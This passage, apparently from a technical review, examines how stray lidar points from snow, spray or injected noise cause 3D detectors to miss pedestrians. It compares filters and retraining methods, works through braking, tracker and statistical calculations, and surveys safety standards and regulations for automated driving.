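Take a pedestrian 85 metres from the KITTI sensor, who returns about five points. Suppose that these form two rows of two points and a third row with one. At the spacing estimated earlier, the points in a row are 27 centimetres apart and the rows 64 centimetres apart. With k = 3, and ignoring points on the ground, the filters have the following effects:

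| Rule | Radius at 85 m | Neighbours of the five points | Points kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 50 cm | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Growing radius, β = 2 | 53 cm | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Growing radius, β = 3 | 80 cm | 3, 3, 4, 4, 2 | 4 |

The fixed rule removes all five of the pedestrian's points along with the snow. The growing radius keeps four of them, but only if the multiplier is large enough.

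A growing radius also works better near the car, where most of the snow is. In the heaviest snowfall in the Canadian dataset, a square eight metres wide contained up to 1,500 snow points. If these were spread evenly through a layer three metres high, each would have about four others within 50 centimetres, and the fixed rule would keep roughly three quarters of them. At four metres from the sensor, the growing radius with β = 3 is less than 4 centimetres, so it would delete nearly all the snow points if r_min is also small.

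Either filter should delete most of the added points in the 2018 test. If 1,000 points are spread evenly over a circle with a 120-metre radius, fewer than 2% have another added point within 50 centimetres. The filters would mainly keep added points that landed near a wall, a hedge or a road user.

### Real points lost along with the snow

Researchers score a snow filter by the share of snow points it removes (its recall) and the share of removed points that were snow (its precision). Kurup and Bos compared DROR with their own filter, DSOR, which deletes a point if its average distance to its nearest neighbours exceeds a threshold that grows with range. *IDSOR* (2026) tested DROR, DSOR, DDIOR and a new filter, also called IDSOR, that uses intensity as well as distance.

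The last column of the next table is calculated for a frame of 100,000 points, 9% of which are snow, the average share in WADS-3D. The calculation assumes that each filter keeps its published precision at that share of snow.

| Test and filter | Snow removed | Deleted points that were snow | Real points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurup and Bos, DROR | 91.9% | 71.5% | 3,300 |
| Kurup and Bos, DSOR | 95.6% | 65.1% | 4,600 |
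| *IDSOR*, DROR | 87% | 87% | 1,200 |
| *IDSOR*, DSOR | 93% | 83% | 1,700 |
| *IDSOR*, IDSOR | 93% | 91% | 800 |
| *IDSOR*, DDIOR | 97% | 47% | 9,800 |

DDIOR removes the most snow but deletes more real points than snow points. The same filters also have quite different precision in the two tests, so a filter's settings and the test frames matter about as much as its design.

Even the best filter in the table could delete many pedestrians. It removes 800 real points, which is less than 1% of those in the frame but enough to make up 160 pedestrians with five points each. Kurup and Bos found that DSOR's wrong deletions lay beyond 20 metres and included treetops, poles and overhead power lines. They do not mention pedestrians, but points on a distant pedestrian have equally few neighbours.

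These scores count points, so they don't show how many road users a detector finds after filtering. Yang and Bos measured the effect on detection, but only for cars, and AP rose clearly on just one of their two datasets. To learn whether a filter helps a detector find pedestrians, testers would have to measure its recall for them before and after filtering, in both clear weather and snow, and separately for each distance.

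Filtering also takes time, because the software must find each point's neighbours. *LIORNet* (2026) calls distance-based filters computationally demanding and mentions variants that reduce the work by turning the point cloud into a flat range image. Another type of filter deletes faint points because snow usually reflects weakly, but it may also delete points from a distant pedestrian in dark clothes.

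### SORBET's retraining on shifted points

Retraining changes how the network responds to the point cloud without changing the point cloud itself. Developers add noise to copies of labelled frames and keep the original labels, so that the network learns to find the same objects in both versions.

Pham and colleagues retrained four of the five SORBET detectors in this way, leaving out Apollo's. One third of the new training frames were unchanged. In the other two thirds, they used uniformly distributed noise to shift points across the whole frame by up to two centimetres. The total number of frames stayed the same.

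| Detector | Reduction in changed detections | Change in mAP for cars |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 6.7% | +0.5 |
| PointRCNN | 0.8% | −0.5 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 10.6% | +0.3 |
| TED | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The reductions must be relative, because only 4.9% of Voxel R-CNN's detections had changed under this noise before retraining. A cut of 10.6% would lower that figure to about 4.4%. For PointRCNN, the number of changed detections would fall from 2,285 to about 2,267, and its results varied by four to seven objects between identical runs. TED could not improve on this measure, because the noise had not changed any of its detections.

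Pham and colleagues call their method naive and their experiment preliminary. They shifted existing points but added no stray ones, so the experiment does not test Baidu's suggestion.

### Retraining on six kinds of noise

Han and colleagues came closer to that suggestion. They paired every clean training frame with a noisy copy, made with one of six kinds of noise at the second-highest of five strengths. The six kinds were fewer points, more points, Gaussian shifts, simulated rain, simulated snow, and background noise. Background noise was the most like the 2018 test.

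They also changed the order in which the network saw the frames. Seven existing detectors processed both versions of each frame, and Han and colleagues merged their boxes and calculated a sensitivity score:

sensitivity = C + (1 − IoU) + 0.5 × U

C is the average change in confidence between matched boxes, IoU is their average overlap seen from above, and U is the share of detections with no match. Suppose the detectors find five cars in the clean frame and four of them in the noisy one. If the confidence of each matched box changes by 0.1 and the average IoU is 0.9, the score is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Training used this consistency test to order the frames from least to most sensitive.

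To save time and memory, they also made the network narrower and had it process fewer points. The table gives the results for cars of moderate difficulty in KITTI:

| Version of PointRCNN | Clean AP | Noisy AP | Time per clean frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.65 | 61.03 | 48.0 ms |
| Full size, retrained on noise | 80.01 | 64.73 | 46.9 ms |
| Narrower, retrained in order of sensitivity | 80.04 | 64.35 | 38.5 ms |
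| Full size, retrained in order of sensitivity | 82.12 | 67.12 | Not reported |

The narrower version gained 3.32 points under noise and took 19.8% less time per frame. The accuracy gain came from retraining, since plain retraining at full size gained slightly more (3.70 points), and the time reduction came from the smaller network. The sorted order helped when the network kept its full size, and that combination did best on both clean and noisy frames.

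The results for pedestrians were less consistent. These are the scores of the original detectors and the narrower, retrained versions on KITTI:

| Detector and class | Clean, original | Clean, retrained | Noisy, original | Noisy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, cars | 80.7 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| PointRCNN, pedestrians | 54.8 | 57.4 | 43.9 | 46.3 |
| PointRCNN, cyclists | 71.1 | 69.5 | 47.9 | 52.8 |
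| SECOND, cars | 81.6 | 79.1 | 62.2 | 67.1 |
| SECOND, pedestrians | 51.2 | 45.0 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| SECOND, cyclists | 66.7 | 66.1 | 45.3 | 48.5 |

SECOND, which uses voxels, lost 6.1 AP points for pedestrians on clean frames and gained only 0.8 on noisy ones. If AP averaged over frames, the net effect would be positive only if at least 88% of frames were as noisy as the test frames. For PointRCNN on cars, the threshold is about 16%. The experiment doesn't show how much of SECOND's drop on clean frames comes from the noise in training and how much from the smaller network.

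Retraining helped most with objects near the sensor. On ONCE, another driving dataset, PointRCNN's AP for cars in noisy frames rose by 15.0 points within 30 metres, 6.6 points from 30 to 50 metres, and 0.02 points beyond 50 metres. Han and colleagues suggest that retraining cannot make up for measurements missing from the frame.

### Learning to remove noise inside the detector

Qu and colleagues add noise to the detector's internal features instead of its training frames. During training, they attach a second network that receives the noisy features and information about the true boxes, and learns to predict the noise. They use its errors to adjust the detector's weights, which pushes the detector towards features that are robust to the noise. They then remove the second network, so it adds no delay when the detector is in use.

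The resulting detector, RSDNet, withstood noise better than the same detector without this training, and its mAP on clean nuScenes frames was also slightly higher, at 68.9 instead of 68.0. The method also works on existing detectors:

| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP at noise 0.10 | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEDNet | 66.8 | 20.4 | 0.18 s |
| HEDNet with the added training | 67.3 | 31.1 | 0.18 s |
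| SAFDNet | 66.7 | 20.2 | 0.15 s |
| SAFDNet with the added training | 67.4 | 30.8 | 0.15 s |

A control experiment supports the explanation that the gain comes from learning to remove noise. When Qu and colleagues kept the second network during training but left out the noise, mAP at a strength of 0.05 was 59.4, about the same as the baseline's 59.8. With the noise it was 64.0, so a larger network alone does not account for the gain.

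The noise tests on RSDNet either move every point or shift, stretch or rotate the whole frame. They don't show whether a few added points beside a building would affect its output.

### Noise that was not in the training data

None of these retraining experiments shows that the gains carry over to unfamiliar noise. Han and colleagues trained and tested on the same six types of noise at the same strength. They also report one score for the whole mixture, so the gain against background noise alone is unknown. Qu and colleagues trained and tested with Gaussian noise, shifts, scaling and rotation, though they applied these to internal features in training and to the points in testing.

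Training on the same kinds of noise used in the test may greatly improve a detector's score. Song and colleagues compared two versions of the image network in RoboDistill, their detector that combines lidar with cameras. With a general-purpose image network, AP for cars in KITTI-C's simulated rain was 56.8. After further training on driving images with the benchmark's own corruptions, it was 86.8. Some of the gain may come from the driving images, but the result still suggests that a high score on familiar corruptions is not good evidence of general robustness.

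A little evidence suggests that training on artificial noise can help in real weather. Hahner and colleagues show a pedestrian surrounded by real snow whom PV-RCNN detected only after training with simulated snow. But this is a single example, and their simulation modelled the physics of snowfall, so random shifts may not work as well.

In a better test, developers would train on five of Han and colleagues' six types of noise, test on the sixth, and repeat this for each type. To test Baidu's suggestion directly, they could train with stray points in some parts of the scene, then test with points at other distances and densities.

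### A confidence for every point

An ordinary point cloud contains no record of how clear each echo was. Goyal and colleagues keep this information for lidars that count single photons, which sort photons by arrival time into narrow slots. The probability they attach to a point is

probability = photons in the fullest slot / all photons recorded for that point

If 12 of 60 photons fall in the fullest slot, the probability is 0.2. Deleting all points with a low probability would also remove real points on dark or distant objects, so the filter takes neighbouring points into account. For each point, it adds up the probabilities of at most 64 points within a radius of 0.2, presumably in metres, divides the sum by 64, and deletes the point if the result is below 0.003.

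A faint point with a probability of 0.02 scores 0.0003 on its own, and the filter deletes it. On the chest of a pedestrian 20 metres away, the same point would have about 16 neighbours, and if these are equally faint, it scores 0.005 and the filter keeps it. Points on the pedestrian 85 metres away have no neighbours within 20 centimetres, so the filter keeps only those with a probability of at least 0.19. Unlike a filter that only counts neighbours, this one can keep an isolated point with a clear echo.

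The method also changes farthest-point sampling, which tends to pick isolated points. Only points with a probability above 0.01 can be sampling centres, but the detector can still use lower-probability points near them.

Goyal and colleagues simulated increasingly strong background light on KITTI and measured PV-RCNN's AP for pedestrians. They compared their method with ordinary signal processing and with a threshold that removes weak peaks:

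| Signal divided by background | Ordinary processing | Threshold | Probabilistic points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.1 | 58.6 | 60.6 |
| 0.05 | 55.8 | 57.7 | 59.1 |
| 0.02 | 50.0 | 54.8 | 59.0 |
| 0.01 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 55.4 |
| 0.005 | 37.0 | 38.6 | 49.5 |

At the worst noise level, probabilistic points raised pedestrian AP by 12.5 points over ordinary processing, but car AP by only 0.6. The threshold raised pedestrian AP in noise but lowered it by 1.5 points on clean data, which fits the concern that simple filters also delete real points.

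Processing a scene took 95 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 87 for ordinary processing. Three separate networks for cleaning point clouds took 755 to 1,345 milliseconds, too slow for a lidar that turns ten times a second.

Car makers cannot add the probabilities to existing recordings, because calculating them requires raw data that most sensors discard. A high probability also would not always mean that a point is relevant. A snowflake close to the sensor can return a strong, clear echo, so the filter would have to identify it by its lack of neighbouring points.

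### Cameras and radar as a backstop

Stray lidar points do not appear in a camera image, so a camera can help find a pedestrian whom the lidar detector has lost. How much it helps depends on the noise. Song and colleagues tested RoboDistill with and without its cameras on nuScenes-C:

| Lidar data | mAP, lidar only | mAP, lidar and cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65.1 | 70.5 |
| Crosstalk | 63.1 | 69.2 |
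| Gaussian noise on every point | 59.8 | 59.9 |

The cameras raised the score by 6.1 points under crosstalk, which gives some lidar points false positions. With noise on every lidar point, they added almost nothing, even though the images were undamaged. Good images therefore do not always make up for bad lidar data. Combining the sensors also takes computing time, and the version in the table processed only three frames a second on a data-centre graphics card.

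Radar is less sensitive than lidar to spray and snow. In Walz and colleagues' spray trials, it kept detecting the car ahead when the wet lidar failed. But a second sensor can compensate for the lidar only if the software acts on objects that the lidar has missed. If the software requires both sensors to agree, it will miss a pedestrian whenever the lidar does.

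## What safety validation can take from these tests

A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres between frames from a lidar that turns ten times a second. If the detector loses a pedestrian for one frame, the car brakes at most 1.4 metres late, which usually does no harm. A ten-frame gap can delay braking by 14 metres, about the distance in which the car could have stopped. Single-frame tests do not measure how long a gap lasts, so a violation rate is only one of several figures needed to estimate the danger.

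### From a missed frame to a collision

Suppose that a pedestrian stands in the car's lane 40 metres ahead and that the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. Ignoring the delay before the brakes act, the car's stopping distance is

v² / (2a) = 13.9² / (2 × 7) = 13.8 metres

The car has 26 metres to spare, so the detector could miss the pedestrian for 18 frames in a row and the car would still stop in time. If the pedestrian first comes into view at 15 metres, missing a single frame would leave the car too little distance to stop.

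Once no spare distance is left, the speed of the impact rises quickly:

| Frames lost | Distance lost | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 m | 16 km/h |
| 3 | 4.2 m | 27 km/h |
| 5 | 6.9 m | 35 km/h |
| 9 | 12.5 m | 48 km/h |

One frame makes so much difference because a braking car loses the most speed per metre just before it stops.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) followed this chain from detector to crash for PointPillars. The paper is a template for part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In their example, a car driving at up to 40 kilometres an hour approaches a stopped car, and PointPillars processes ten frames a second. They calculated from physics and simulation that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracker drops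 an object only after nine misses in a row, so a hazard takes at least 14 missed frames.

In uncrowded KITTI frames with a car ahead, PointPillars missed that car 5.2% of the time. Salay and colleagues raised this rate to 6.7% to allow for sampling error and assumed that misses are independent. With these assumptions, the chance of 14 or more misses in a 55-frame approach is about 1 in 87,000.

Salay and colleagues had only 67 frames of crowded scenes, and PointPillars missed the car in three of them. That is a lower rate, 4.5%, but the allowance for sampling error raised it to 11%, and the chance of 14 misses to 0.2%. Crowded scenes make up about 4% of the data but account for almost 90% of the estimated risk, mainly because there were so few frames to test. Even 11% is probably too low, because the approximation used to calculate it works badly with only three misses. An exact calculation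 gives about 15%, which puts the chance of 14 misses above 3%.

The combined upper limit for both kinds of scene is one dangerous sequence in about 10,000 approaches. The paper assumes a stopped car at every junction and a junction every 500 metres, so this equals one dangerous sequence every 5,000 kilometres. That rate would be far too high for a real car, but it is a cautious limit from a worked example, and the paper does not present it as an assessment of PointPillars.

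### Three misses in a row

Such results depend heavily on whether misses are assumed to be independent from frame to frame. The 2.7% rate from the Apollo test with ten added points can serve only as a stand-in for one pedestrian's risk of being missed in each frame, because the test counted frames that lost any obstacle. If misses are independent, the chance of three in a row, starting from a given frame, is 0.027³, or about 1 in 51,000. If the cause persists so that every miss continues into the next two frames, the chance is 2.7%, or 1 in 37.

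Most real cases probably lie in between:

| Chance of another miss straight after a miss | Three in a row from a given frame | Average gap at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (independent) | 0.002% | 1 frame, 1.4 m |
| 50% | 0.7% | 2 frames, 2.8 m |
| 90% | 2.2% | 10 frames, 14 m |
| 100% | 2.7% | Until the cause ends |

Salay and colleagues would treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, and those caused by an object's reflective surface as dependent, because the surface stays the same. Errors caused by stray points seem to have something of both. The points change between frames, since a snowflake is somewhere else a tenth of a second later, but whether they cause an error also depends on the pedestrian, and a pedestrian in a dark coat at the edge of the lidar's range is hard to detect in every frame.

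Suppose that 95% of pedestrians are never at risk and the remaining 5% have a 54% chance of being missed in each frame. The average miss rate is still 2.7%, and the noise is still new in each frame. But the chance of three misses in a row is 0.8%, about 400 times the figure for independent misses. The Apollo rates flattened as the number of points grew, which would fit a small group of vulnerable detections. Other causes of misses, such as droplets on the sensor's housing or exhaust behind a car, persist from frame to frame.

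Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may miss an unusual car in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of this kind, those cars alone would produce ten times the risk that the researchers calculated for all approaches. To measure how long misses last, testers could add new random points to every frame of a continuous recording and time each gap in detection.

### How a tracker closes gaps and delays new objects

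When the detector misses a known object, a tracker can keep tracking it by predicting its position from its earlier movement. A tracker that tolerates nine misses in a row can bridge a gap of almost a second, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 12.5 metres. The prediction assumes that the object keeps moving as it did before. If a pedestrian at the kerb steps off just after the detector loses them, they can be 1.3 metres from the predicted position by the end of the gap.

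A longer tracker memory preserves false objects as well as real ones, so developers cannot simply extend it. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a nuScenes example in which a nonexistent object stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds.

To keep such ghosts off the list, many trackers accept a new object only after several detections. This rule can delay a real pedestrian. If the tracker requires r detections in a row and the detector finds the pedestrian with probability p in each frame, independently, the average wait in frames is

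(1 − pʳ) / ((1 − p) × pʳ)

With r = 3, this gives the following delays:

| Chance of detection per frame | Average wait | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 frames | 4.2 m |
| 97.3% | 3.2 frames | 4.4 m |
| 80% | 4.8 frames | 6.6 m |
| 50% | 14 frames | 19 m |

A pedestrian whom the detector finds only half the time is much safer once the tracker has registered them, because the chance that nine misses in a row begin at any given frame is then 1 in 512. Until then, the missed detections make the car travel an average of 19 metres further before it responds. Stray points are therefore likely to do the most harm when someone steps out from behind a parked van, so testers should report the first second of each appearance separately. A looser rule for registering a pedestrian, such as three detections in the last five frames, would shorten the delay but cause the tracker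 to register more objects that aren't there.

### What a test without failures can prove

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is about 0.3%. One failure raises the bound to 4.7/N, and three raise it to 7.8/N.

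Successive frames are not independent trials. A thousand frames can come from 20 pedestrians, each in view for five seconds, and a detector that finds one of them in the first frame will probably do so in the next. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials,

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of frames per pedestrian and ρ is the correlation between results for the same pedestrian. For the 20 pedestrians, the correction changes the bound as follows:

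| Correlation | Effective trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 15% |

A test without failures gives no information about the correlation, so the safest choice is to count pedestrians instead of frames. Testing one frame with 50 different sets of scattered points gives good evidence about that frame, but covers only the pedestrians in it.

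Proving a very low failure rate takes a lot of data. To show that the detector dangerously loses fewer than one pedestrian in a million, a tester would need three million separate encounters without a failure. At five seconds each, those encounters would fill more than 4,000 hours of recordings with a pedestrian always in view. The result would apply only to the tested version of the software, and developers may retrain the network every few weeks.

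### From a violation rate to a rate on the road

Unlike a violation rate, a failure rate on the road also depends on how often stray points occur. Following the way Salay and colleagues divide the risk, the rate of crashes from one cause is the product of four terms:

- how often the car meets a situation in which a miss could cause a crash, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead
- how often the disturbing condition is present in that situation
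- how often the detector then misses the pedestrian for long enough to matter
- how often such a gap ends in a crash

Single-frame tests supply part of the third term. Suppose that the gap becomes dangerous in 0.7% of encounters with stray points, the figure for three misses in a row when half of all misses continue into the next frame. With the same test result, the overall rate is 1 in 15,000 encounters if stray points are present in one encounter in 100, but 1 in 1.5 million if they are present in one in 10,000.

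Nobody seems to have measured the second term, which is how often stray points occur in ordinary traffic. The published counts of snow points come from drives that researchers chose because they had snow. A manufacturer can instead start from the risk it accepts. If that is one dangerous gap in a million encounters, the condition can be present in at most about one encounter in 7,000. Recordings from its own cars could then show whether stray points are that rare.

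### What standards and regulations ask for

A detector can lose a pedestrian because of stray points even when every part is working as designed. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards like this, which arise from a function's limits rather than from a fault. Under the standard, the snow or spray that sets off the failure is a triggering condition, and developers have to look for such conditions and assess the risk. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers safety-related errors of AI components in vehicles. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, gives guidance on designing and validating whole automated driving systems. UL 4600, first published by the US standards organisation UL in 2020, requires a safety case for autonomous products. Developers are expected to justify their own limits under these documents, none of which sets a maximum rate at which a lidar detector may lose pedestrians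 in noise.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the EU approval of fully automated driving systems. Its definition of operational safety covers hazards from "false/missed detection" and from conditions such as fog and rain. The system must detect and respond to pedestrians and other relevant objects in the conditions it was designed for. The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria, derives its validation targets from them and reports the uncertainty of its results, so a violation rate without an uncertainty interval would be poor evidence.

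A manufacturer can exclude heavy snow from the permitted conditions, but the system must then recognise when snow is too heavy and bring the car to a safe stop. It could detect such snow partly by counting isolated lidar points near the car, which researchers already use to estimate snowfall.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the definition of operational safety unchanged and added rules for cars that park themselves. These cars may drive no faster than 30 kilometres an hour and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in their path. Examiners test each car with the smallest road user its system is supposed to detect, which they place in front of the car, for example behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing.

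On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules have the same content in two legal forms, which GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, lists as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring it on the road. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and virtual test environments must meet criteria for credibility. Simulated snow or random points would presumably have to meet these criteria too, which would be difficult for points placed where no laser pulse could have produced them.

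According to GlobalAutoRegs' record of a March meeting, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass marks. A manufacturer could therefore pass without running a test like Zhou and Sun's, unless the examiners ask for one.

WAM expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but the secretary of the responsible working party, quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because it falls under a 1958 agreement that gives countries six months to object to a new regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) shows that guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft in spring 2026. It was due to go before the working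 party in September.

The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation, but that does not make it US law. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for comments from the US road safety agency NHTSA, each party to the agreement must first go through its own national process and may decide not to adopt the rules. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and a 2021 NHTSA order requires them to report certain crashes involving automated cars. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard of a careful and competent human driver. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

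### Whether every violation is a defect

Zhou and Sun treated every lost obstacle as a software error. The best argument for this view is that the requirement has no exceptions. A detector that loses a pedestrian because of a point behind a building is using information that should not matter, and nobody can list in advance every scene where this would be dangerous. Harmless violations are also much more common than dangerous ones, so testers who count them find a weakness sooner. Speth and colleagues found about 48,000 violations, of which only 342 moved a road user out of the car's lane. If both kinds have the same cause, a tester who waits for a dangerous one needs about 140 times as many tests.

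No developer can reach zero violations, because a trained network will always have some detections close to the cut-off. Trying to reach zero may also make the detector worse. Han and colleagues' smaller, retrained version of SECOND lost more accuracy for pedestrians on clean frames than it gained on noisy ones.

Other researchers count only errors that could change what the car does. Salay and colleagues ignore misses that are harmless in the situation under study. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) points out that mAP is about the same whether a detector invents an object directly in front of the car or 30 metres behind it. It proposes comparing the route that planning software chooses from the detector's boxes with the route it chooses from the true ones. In a test that deleted five vehicles from each scene, the penalty was larger when the vehicles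 were close or fast.

Several later measures don't need a planner:

- Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, weight each object by its speed, direction, distance, size and the damage that a collision could cause.
- *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* rates a missed object by the hardest braking it would demand, and a false one by the speed the car loses. For the pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the necessary braking rises from 2.4 to 3.7 metres per second squared after ten missed frames.
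- *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe errors from unsafe ones. If the detector places a car too close, the vehicle stops early, but if it places the car too far away, the vehicle may hit it. IoU can be the same for both errors.

Like mAP, a weighted score can stay high when the detector misses a pedestrian, if it does well on many other objects. *EPSM* (2025), which rates object and lane detection together, warns that its score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. The best check is whether a better score goes with fewer crashes. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) makes this comparison in a simulator where the detector's output affects how the car drives.

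The Uber crash is the strongest argument against judging detection errors by their effect on the planned route. For much of the approach, Uber's software predicted that Elaine Herzberg would stay still or continue along the next lane. If the detector had lost her during those seconds, the planned route would probably have been the same, and a measure based on that planner would have rated the loss as harmless. Errors in the planner's predictions carry over to the measure. Using a cautious planner that assumes pedestrians may cross anywhere would reduce this problem.

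Developers have good reason to investigate every violation that recurs when a test is repeated, since it may reveal a cause they can remove. But the number of violations is a poor basis for deciding whether a car may go on the road, because one long gap in detection near the car can matter more than a thousand short ones at 60 metres.

### Where each test fits in a safety case

Each test supports a different claim in a safety case:

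| Claim | Suitable evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Points outside the ROI do not affect detections inside it | Added points, with repeated runs of unchanged frames | How often such points occur |
| The detector finds nearby pedestrians in snow or spray | Labelled recordings in real weather, with recall for each distance | Weather and places not in the recordings |
| The detector tolerates ordinary measurement error | Small random shifts of all points, as in SORBET | Added or missing points |
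| Gaps are too short to matter | Continuous recordings, run with the tracker | Rare causes that persist |
| The car copes with the gaps that remain | Simulated drives with deliberately inserted misses | Errors in the simulator |
| The condition is as rare as assumed | Weather records and data from cars in use | New places and seasons |

Unlike the others, the first claim is refuted by a single repeatable violation. If the developer crops the frame to the ROI before detection, the design supports most of this claim, and the test mainly has to check that the crop works. The other claims need a numerical limit, which should come from the four-part calculation, not from the score the detector achieves.

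Salay and colleagues suggest inserting random misses into simulated drives and counting the crashes. Testers could use the lengths of the detection gaps they measured with stray points, so that the simulated misses last as long as the real ones. If they made the misses independent from frame to frame instead, the tracker would bridge almost all of them and the car would look safer than it is.

Optimised attacks do not provide a rate for any of these claims, because nobody knows how often such an arrangement of points would occur by chance. But they can refute a claim that no small change makes the detector miss a pedestrian, and they belong in the part of the safety case that deals with deliberate interference.

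Once cars are in use, the manufacturer can check the estimates. If a pedestrian disappears from the lidar detector's list while the camera still detects them, the car could save the raw frames for engineers to rerun without the isolated points. The number of pedestrians who reappear in these reruns, per thousand hours of driving, gives a first estimate of how common the failure is. This count would not include cases that both sensors miss.
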